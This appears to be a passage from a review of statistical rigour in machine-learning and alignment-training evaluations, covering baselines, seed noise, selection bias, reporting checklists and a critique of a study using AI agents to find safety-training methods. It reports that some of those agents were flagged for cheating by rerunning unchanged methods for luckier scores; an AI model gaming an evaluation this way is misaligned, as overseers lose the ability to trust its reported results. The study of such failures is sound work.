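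The 40% figure for worst-case testing depends heavily on the mix of papers sampled. All four papers on red-teaming, safety evaluation and robustness got a yes, and none of the six on RLHF and interpretability did. A sample with twice as many red-teaming papers would have produced a much higher figure, even if researchers worked the same way.

The pilot's main limitation for judging training methods is that none of its markers measures tuning, seeds, baselines or statistical power. Only the four RLHF papers are likely to compare training methods. A practice that none of those four followed could still be fairly common, since the Wilson interval for zero out of four extends to 49%. Only one person coded the papers, so it is unknown how often a second coder would have disagreed. The larger study was still in progress when Navaie published the pilot.

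### Error bars in benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger audit, covering papers that introduce new tests for language models. It narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 benchmark papers through a keyword search of titles and abstracts, screening by a language model, and review by 29 experts. Of those 445 papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

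Most of these papers score existing models on a new test, so the 16% figure doesn't show how often papers on training methods report uncertainty. It also doesn't measure how large the differences between models were. In its summary of the review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the figure doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise. A 30-point gap on 2,000 questions doesn't need a significance test, although a two-point gap does.

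The coding in Bean and colleagues' review was only moderately reliable. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Agreement about statistical tests in particular could be better or worse than this average. Miscoding could change the 16% figure by several points, but it is unlikely that most of the papers used proper statistics.

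Error bars would also have covered only part of the uncertainty, because the usual formulas for sampling error treat the items as a random draw from all the items researchers could have used. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and about 39% relied at least partly on whatever items were easiest to obtain.

### Weak baselines for equation solvers

The review of equation solvers mentioned earlier is unusual because it combines an audit with re-runs. It covers partial differential equations, which describe things such as how a fluid moves. Standard numerical methods solve these equations approximately, and many papers claim that a neural network can do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve such equations for fluids and related problems.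 They found 82 that compared speeds, and 76 of those claimed that machine learning was faster.

They judged each of the 76 comparisons by two rules. A paper had to compare the solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time, because the same numerical method can run orders of magnitude faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The baseline also had to be an efficient numerical method for that equation. Sixty papers (79%) broke at least one rule. Of these, 25 used an inefficient baseline, and the other 35 broke only the rule about equal accuracy or time. Two more papers were doubtful, and the 14 with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

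McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. In seven, the numerical method beat the neural network. One network went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower. In the other three, the network was still ahead, but by less. In one case it was 7 times faster instead of 1,000.

The seven-out-of-ten figure can't be applied to the whole field, or even to the 76 papers, because McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on simple problems, and all ten had a weak baseline by their rules. In six cases, they labeled the baseline weak because their own re-run had found a much better one. The re-runs therefore show that weak baselines can change the result, often completely, but not how often the 14 papers with fair baselines would hold up.

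They also looked for signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. For contrast, they took a random sample of 60 papers on a type of neural solver that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only 5 of these papers (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 (80%) that claimed to beat standard methods. Part of this difference comes from how the papers were selected, because a paper could enter the group of 76 only if it compared speeds. Researchers may also use the slower type of solver for reasons other than speed. But only 7 of the 60 papers reported the speed comparison anywhere, which suggests that papers seldom report it when the new method is slower.

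### Fine-tuning gains within the noise

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Jeon, Cho and Suh tested five public models and one of their own on five tasks. The models are large networks pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. For each of the 30 combinations of model and task, they fine-tuned the pretrained model and an identical network that started from random weights, using five seeds. The "gain" is the difference between the two results, so it measures the benefit of pretraining rather than of a new fine-tuning method.

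The average gain was positive in 23 of the 30 combinations, but it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds in only five. One combination had a clear loss by the same standard. A single seed would sometimes have been misleading. For one model and task, one seed gave a loss of 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the average over five seeds was a gain of 0.059.

Some of the other 18 positive gains may be real, because Jeon and colleagues' bar, which they call a heuristic, is stricter than the usual threshold. Averaging over five seeds reduces the noise, so a gain of twice the standard deviation is about four standard errors from zero, and the usual threshold for that many runs is 2.8. Their 95% intervals excluded zero for seven gains and two losses. If pretraining made no difference and the 30 results were independent, 23 or more positive gains would occur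 only about 0.3% of the time. The results share models and datasets, so the real probability is higher, but pretraining probably does help on some tasks where five seeds couldn't show it.

Two of the five clear gains belong to the model that Jeon and colleagues built themselves. They had chosen its checkpoint by its results on one of the two tasks where it showed those gains, which also weakens the evidence.

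The study also gives an example of test-set selection. Researchers often measure how much useful information each layer of a model contains and report the best layer. When Jeon and colleagues chose that layer by its test score instead of its validation score, the reported peak rose by 0.034 on average. In 9 of 36 cases, the best layer appeared to beat the final layer only because they chose it on the test data.

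### Why suspicious papers give inflated rates

People who re-evaluate published work rarely choose papers at random. They tend to pick results that look too good, starting scores that look too low or methods that many people use. Let π be the true share of papers whose gains would vanish in a fair comparison, and suppose that re-evaluators are *w* times as likely to choose one of those papers as a sound one. The expected share of vanishing gains among the papers they choose is

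*w*π / (*w*π + 1 − π)

If 30% of all gains would vanish and *w* is 3, about 56% of the re-evaluated gains will vanish. Nobody knows *w*, so the true rate can't be calculated from a published re-evaluation. If seven out of ten re-evaluated gains vanished, the estimated true rate would be 70% if the ten were chosen at random, 44% if *w* were 3 and 19% if *w* were 10. Chance adds more uncertainty, because even with random selection the 95% interval for seven out of ten runs from about 40% to 89%.

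Publication probably adds to the bias, because a re-run that confirms the original result makes a less interesting paper. Other biases make the problems look less common than they are. Researchers can re-run a method only if its developers released enough code and data, and those developers may be more careful than average. Audits also miss choices that papers don't mention. Stoltz and colleagues point out that researchers can choose which competing models and benchmarks to report, and a reader who sees only the final table can't count the ones they left out.

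### Why there is no single rate

The published counts can't be averaged because they use different units. Lee and colleagues counted papers, Card and colleagues counted individual claims of a new best score, and Jeon and colleagues counted combinations of model and task. If one of a paper's ten comparisons is bad, whether the paper should be counted as bad depends on whether that comparison supports its main claim.

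The definition of failure also varies. McGreivy and Hakim don't include in their seven a solver that was supposedly 1,000 times faster and turned out to be 7 times faster, because it still beat the baseline. It would count as a failure if the test were whether the published size of the gain was right. The same question arises for RLVR papers whose gains shrank but didn't disappear after a correction to the starting score.

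Multiplying these rates together wouldn't reliably estimate how many papers avoid both problems. If 72% of papers don't tune the baseline's learning rate and 84% don't report uncertainty, it doesn't follow that only about 4% do both, because the two figures come from different kinds of paper and careful researchers probably tend to do both. Researchers also copy settings from one another, which spreads problems between papers. If 20 LoRA papers took the same poor learning rate from one source, that would be one mistake repeated 20 times, and the next group of methods might not share it.

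Estimating how often published gains in alignment training survive fair re-runs would require a random sample of papers, a definition of a surviving gain fixed in advance, and a fair re-run of every comparison. If the true rate were near one half, about 96 papers would be needed to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. With 20 tuning trials and eight final runs for each of two methods, as in the invented example, each paper would need 56 training runs, and the whole sample almost 5,400. A sample of 30 papers would need only about 1,700 runs, but the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

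## Checking a reported gain

Re-running one comparison properly can take 56 training runs, which few readers or reviewers have the resources for. But checking the paper and its files often reveals the same problems a re-run would. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, and to stop if one explains the whole gain.

| Check | Work needed | Weakens the claim | Doesn't weaken it |
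|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the starting model's score with the official one | Minutes | The paper's score is lower by about as much as the reported gain, on the same test | The two scores come from different items or numbers of attempts |
| 2. Find the search range and number of trials for each method | Minutes | The baseline had fewer trials, or its best setting was at the edge of the range | The methods ended up with different settings |
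| 3. See which data the researchers used to choose settings, checkpoints and prompts | Minutes | They chose the new method's on test data and the baseline's elsewhere | They chose both on test data, from equally many candidates, and the gap is large |
| 4. Identify what the error bars cover | Minutes | The bars cover only the test items, but the claim is about the method | The bars of the two methods overlap |
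| 5. Recompute the test from item-level outputs | An hour or two | The gap depends on a few groups of near-identical prompts | A few corrected labels move the gap slightly |
| 6. Re-evaluate the released models | Hours of computing | The gap shrinks on new prompts or with a better judge | Both scores move by the same amount |
| 7. Retrain the baseline at a few learning rates | A few training runs | Another rate closes most of the gap | The baseline does no better at any of them |
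| 8. Repeat both trainings | Many training runs | The average gap over the new runs is close to zero, with a narrow interval | The new method loses in one repeat |

A missing detail isn't a failed check, and an email to the researchers may supply it.

Readers can often calculate what an unlabelled error bar measures. In the invented example, sampling error on 300 prompts would give A's 12% a bar of ± 1.9 points for one standard error or ± 3.7 points for a 95% interval. A bar that matches either value almost certainly leaves out variation from retraining. The overlap between the intervals for A and B is a poor reason to dismiss the gain, because both models answered the same prompts.

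Item-level outputs matter because readers can't compute a paired test from totals alone. If a paper reports only that A gave 36 harmful answers and B gave 24, readers can't tell how many prompts both failed on. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.0005 if B failed only on prompts where A also failed, and 0.12 if the two never failed on the same prompt.

Testing released models on new prompts can reveal that the researchers chose settings using the original prompts, but it can't reveal that a training run was lucky.

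Critics who retrain a baseline can make the same mistakes they are checking for. If a critic tries three equally good learning rates and reports the best result on the 300 test prompts, luck alone could raise the baseline's score by up to 1.6 points.

A single failed repeat is also weak evidence against a reported gain. If B is really four points better and scores vary between runs by 2.5 points, one new run of each method on 300 new prompts would show no advantage for B about one time in six.

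### A search by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that AI agents found training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. The project came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It is a demanding case for these checks because the agents tried about 150 methods on most of the problems.

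Each search began with four agents that surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agent then posted the result for the others to read. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

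For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

Raising the share of safe answers from 88% to 92% would close a third of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Each problem also had one benchmark that the agents couldn't see.

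| Failure | Target model | Held-out benchmark | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 44 | 96 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | DeceptionBench | 163 | 82 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | InjecAgent | 151 | 79 |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | Phi-4-mini | StrongREJECT | 152 | 67 |
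| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | Scenes using WinoBias occupations | 170 | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | PrivaCI-Bench, European data law | 209 | 57 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | MACHIAVELLI, unseen games | 162 | 41 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | SummEdits | 200 | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | SciQ science questions | 188 | 39 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's belief) | Qwen3.5-2B | SYCON-Bench, false premises | 221 | 26 |

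The top method in each search beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. For further tests, Chen and colleagues picked whichever leading method had the best held-out score. They acknowledge that this turns the held-out benchmark into validation data, and they used two other tests that played no part in the choice. One was Petri, an automated audit in which a Claude model invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour and rates the worst response from 1 (safe) to 10. The other applied the method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

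### Which of its claims hold up

The improvement over the untrained models looks real. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every audit, and they still worked after retraining on the larger models, so lucky training runs are unlikely to explain the improvement.

Luck in picking the best of 150 methods is also unlikely to explain the gain, because mid-ranked methods improved audit scores about as much as the winner did. Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the ranking for two failures, with 100 conversations each. On deception, the score fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.7 with the winner and 5.4 with a mid-ranked method. On prompt injection, it fell from 8.7 to 2.1 and 2.5, respectively.

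The exact percentages in the table are less trustworthy. Choosing methods by their test scores is enough to overfit, even if the agent never sees the test examples. Chen and colleagues overlook this when they write that such an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark". If 150 equally good methods each scored about 50% on 200 independent items, the best score would be about 9 points above that method's true score by luck, or about 5 if the score were an average over three such benchmarks. Luck can't explain a result like 82%, but it could decide the order of the leading methods.

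A monitoring program flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One reached the top three, but none became a reported method.

The untrained scores may also be slightly too low. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the eligible model with the most room to improve, which favours models that happened to score badly in that test. The paper describes no frozen control that would measure this effect. The audit is less prone to it because it scored the untrained models again in new conversations.

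A more important gap is that the main results use an untrained model as the baseline, so they don't show whether a good prompt or ordinary SFT would have done as well. The paper reports no prompted baseline, although one of the human proposals it reprints cites an experiment in which telling a model to be honest raised honesty by 9 to 12 points.

It does test SFT on sycophancy, where a search limited to SFT closed at most 6.0% of the gap and an unrestricted search closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search, but other sycophancy searches with slightly different set-ups closed between 17% and 34%, so a 20-point difference is probably more than noise. Allowing one extra training objective, which keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, raised the SFT result to 18.7%. The remaining difference of about 8 points could be due to chance. None of these comparisons used the held-out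 benchmark or the audit.

Chen and colleagues repeated the whole unrestricted search several times for six of the failures, which is rare and valuable because it shows variation in the search as well as in training. They trained each human proposal with three seeds. But they report no repeat training runs for the winning methods on the original target models, so readers can't tell how much a method's score varies from run to run. They call their tests of which parts of the set-up matter only suggestive, because results varied more between repeats than between set-ups.

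### Capability and the human comparison

The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. It tested these with 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school-level maths problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with checkable instructions (IFEval). A method failed only if its 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With so few items, the measured score would have to drop by about 11 to 13 points, so a method with a true loss of 12 points would pass about half the time.

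Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Each drop was within its own margin of error, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, the probability of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't quite independent, because some share a target model, but the loss is probably real. Such a loss would also be expected from agents that try to maximise safety scores and are not penalised for losses below the limit.

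The paper's abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability". Chen and colleagues are more careful in the web version's summary, where they write "largely preserving". Their appendix is more accurate still, explaining that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

It is also unclear whether the main jailbreak search checked for excessive refusals. The description of the main experiments lists only the three capability tests, but an appendix on a later jailbreak experiment calls the limit on refusals "unchanged", which suggests the main search had one too. The check could make a large difference. In the later experiment, methods that exceeded the limit closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, while methods that stayed within it closed 28.6%.

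The comparison with people has the least support. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 training ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 82% of the gap, while no human idea closed more than 68%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9).

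But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while five agents worked at once and saw a score after every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result does show that a search with feedback beats untested proposals, which is useful because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

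They also started 30 searches from the human ideas. These did about as well as 30 unguided searches, and they suggest from this that agents may not need human guidance. But each failure had only one to seven searches of each kind, so the comparison doesn't establish that guided and unguided searches do equally well. The agents could also abandon the human idea they started from, so the comparison doesn't show how good those ideas would be after tuning.

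In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose among its attempts, so the 65% is a validation score. A fresh audit of both models would better test how close they are.

Together, the checks support the claim that automated search can find training that reduces these measured behaviours in small models. They don't establish whether the resulting methods work better than a prompt or than ideas people have had a chance to test, or how much the methods reduce helpfulness. The paper links to its code and benchmarks, so other groups could start by testing the prompted baseline, which needs no training.

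### Checklists

Many of these omissions are easy to avoid, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce them. There is much less evidence about whether these proposals change what researchers do.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on that year's programme, found that 34% of responses to a question about whether the checklist answers helped in judging a paper were "yes". According to the instructions reprinted in *Lost in the Request* (2026), organisers now reject submissions without a checklist, but researchers may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason, such as error bars needing too much computation. Under the guidance reprinted in *ReviewGuard* (2026), researchers should also state which sources of variation their error bars capture, which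 would make the fourth check trivial.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracked seven kinds of documentation at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. Most of the improvement came before the conferences required checklists. Of the 35 combinations of conference and kind of documentation, only 15 improved faster afterwards, fewer than the half one might expect if checklists had no effect. Descriptions of hardware were an exception, particularly at NeurIPS. A practice that most papers already follow can't keep spreading at the same speed, so these results don't prove that checklists fail.

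*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found signs that reporting improved after language-processing conferences adopted a checklist, then changed little over the next year. That evidence comes partly from researchers' own answers, which may overstate how well they report their work.

A common objection to checklists is that people fill them in without changing their experiments. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented their results could complete it just as easily. An AI assistant that NeurIPS tried in 2024 could check whether a paper claimed to report error bars, but not whether they came from real runs.

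That is a serious limit if the concern is fraud, but most problems with fine-tuning comparisons are honest omissions, and a checklist can expose those if it asks for numbers. Someone who never tuned the baseline can truthfully answer "yes" to "Did you report your hyperparameters?" but would have to reveal the omission to truthfully answer "How many learning rates did you try for each method?"

### Preregistration

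Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, design and analysis plan before they run it, and later report any departures. In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan in advance and agree to publish the result whatever it is. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people often use "preregistration" for both.

The best evidence that registered reports have an effect comes from psychology. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites work showing that they increased the publication of null results. Researchers who choose this format may differ from those who don't, so the format may not explain the whole increase. In language processing, *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argued for registered reports when the field rarely discussed them.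 NeurIPS hosted workshops on the idea in 2020 and 2021 (cited in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023), but these are evidence of interest rather than of changed practice.

The main objection to preregistration is that much machine-learning research is exploratory, and a fixed plan would slow it down. Researchers can avoid most of that delay by exploring freely and registering only the final comparison, with its main measure, number of runs and test prompts. Registered reports can also save money, because reviewers may spot a missing baseline before anyone pays for the training.

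Automated research could do part of this with almost no extra effort. In Chen and colleagues' study, every agent had to write a short description of its method and the reasons for it, and the system locked that description before training began. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing the result. It doesn't correct for choosing the best of 150 results, so a plan also has to specify how the winner will be chosen and tested.

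### Releasing results and repeating them

Ulmer and colleagues recommend publishing model weights, predictions and the exact evaluation script, along with the range searched for every hyperparameter and the number of trials. Such releases have clearly helped people find errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues could re-test reasoning models because their developers had published the weights, and Podstawski found the mismatched labels in a graph dataset by reading released code. But evidence is lacking that researchers run better comparisons when they expect this scrutiny.

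Item-level outputs take little space to release, since a file with one label for each of 300 prompts and two models is a few kilobytes. Safety researchers have reason to withhold prompts, answers or models that might help someone cause harm. They can still publish the labels, with a number in place of each prompt's text, which is enough to recompute a paired test. Navaie suggests that researchers who withhold material should list what is missing, give the reason, explain how others can get access, and state when they will reconsider.

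Shared evaluation code removes differences in prompts and answer checkers, which accounted for several of the disputed RLVR gains. But any mistake in the code can affect the results of everyone who uses it.

Independent replication is the only remedy that tests the training itself. For any major safety claim, Navaie would require at least one replication by an outside group trying to break the result, though none of the ten papers in the pilot cited one. There is some evidence that outside criticism changes papers. Shao and colleagues added a warning to theirs after other groups disputed the gains from random rewards, but one example doesn't show how often this happens or whether later papers by other groups improve.

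Replicating every reported gain would cost too much and delay useful work. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers publish early results with modest claims, and to require outside replication when developers plan to rely on a method for safety. The outside group can start with checks that don't require retraining, and retrain only if the result passes them.

### A reporting template

A good report gives enough detail for readers to see how far the claim applies. Krishnamachari also recommends showing where the method doesn't help. "B cuts harmful answers by a third" is accurate for the invented example, but it leaves out nearly all the detail a reader needs. A fuller report could fit in one table, like the one below. Its entries assume one training run per method, and any details new to the example are also invented.

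| Item | Entry for the invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This model trained with B gives fewer harmful answers than this model trained with A. We make no claim about the methods in general. |
| Starting model | 18% harmful answers in our test and 17% in its developers' test on the same prompts |
| Other baseline | Starting model with a safety instruction: 11% |
| Tuning | 20 trials per method, with both best learning rates inside the range searched |
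| Selection | Settings chosen on 200 separate validation prompts, final checkpoint kept |
| Test | 300 prompts from separate sources, used once, with one answer per prompt and identical settings |
| Judge | Two people labelled all 600 answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| Result | 36 harmful answers for A and 24 for B. A alone failed on 21 prompts and B alone on 9. |
| Gap between these models | 4.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.5), covering the choice of prompts and sampled answers |
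| Gap between the methods | Run-to-run noise not measured. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the interval would be about −4 to 12. |
| Helpfulness | A answered 225 of 250 harmless requests and B answered 222. A loss of up to about 7 points remains possible. |
| Where B doesn't help | Fraud: five harmful answers from each model |
| Released | Code, all settings tried, both models and the 600 labels. Prompts available on request. |

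The researchers should write the claim last, because the other rows determine how much they can claim. If they trained each method eight times, tested on about 1,000 prompts and still found a clear gap, they could instead claim that B works better than A from this starting model.
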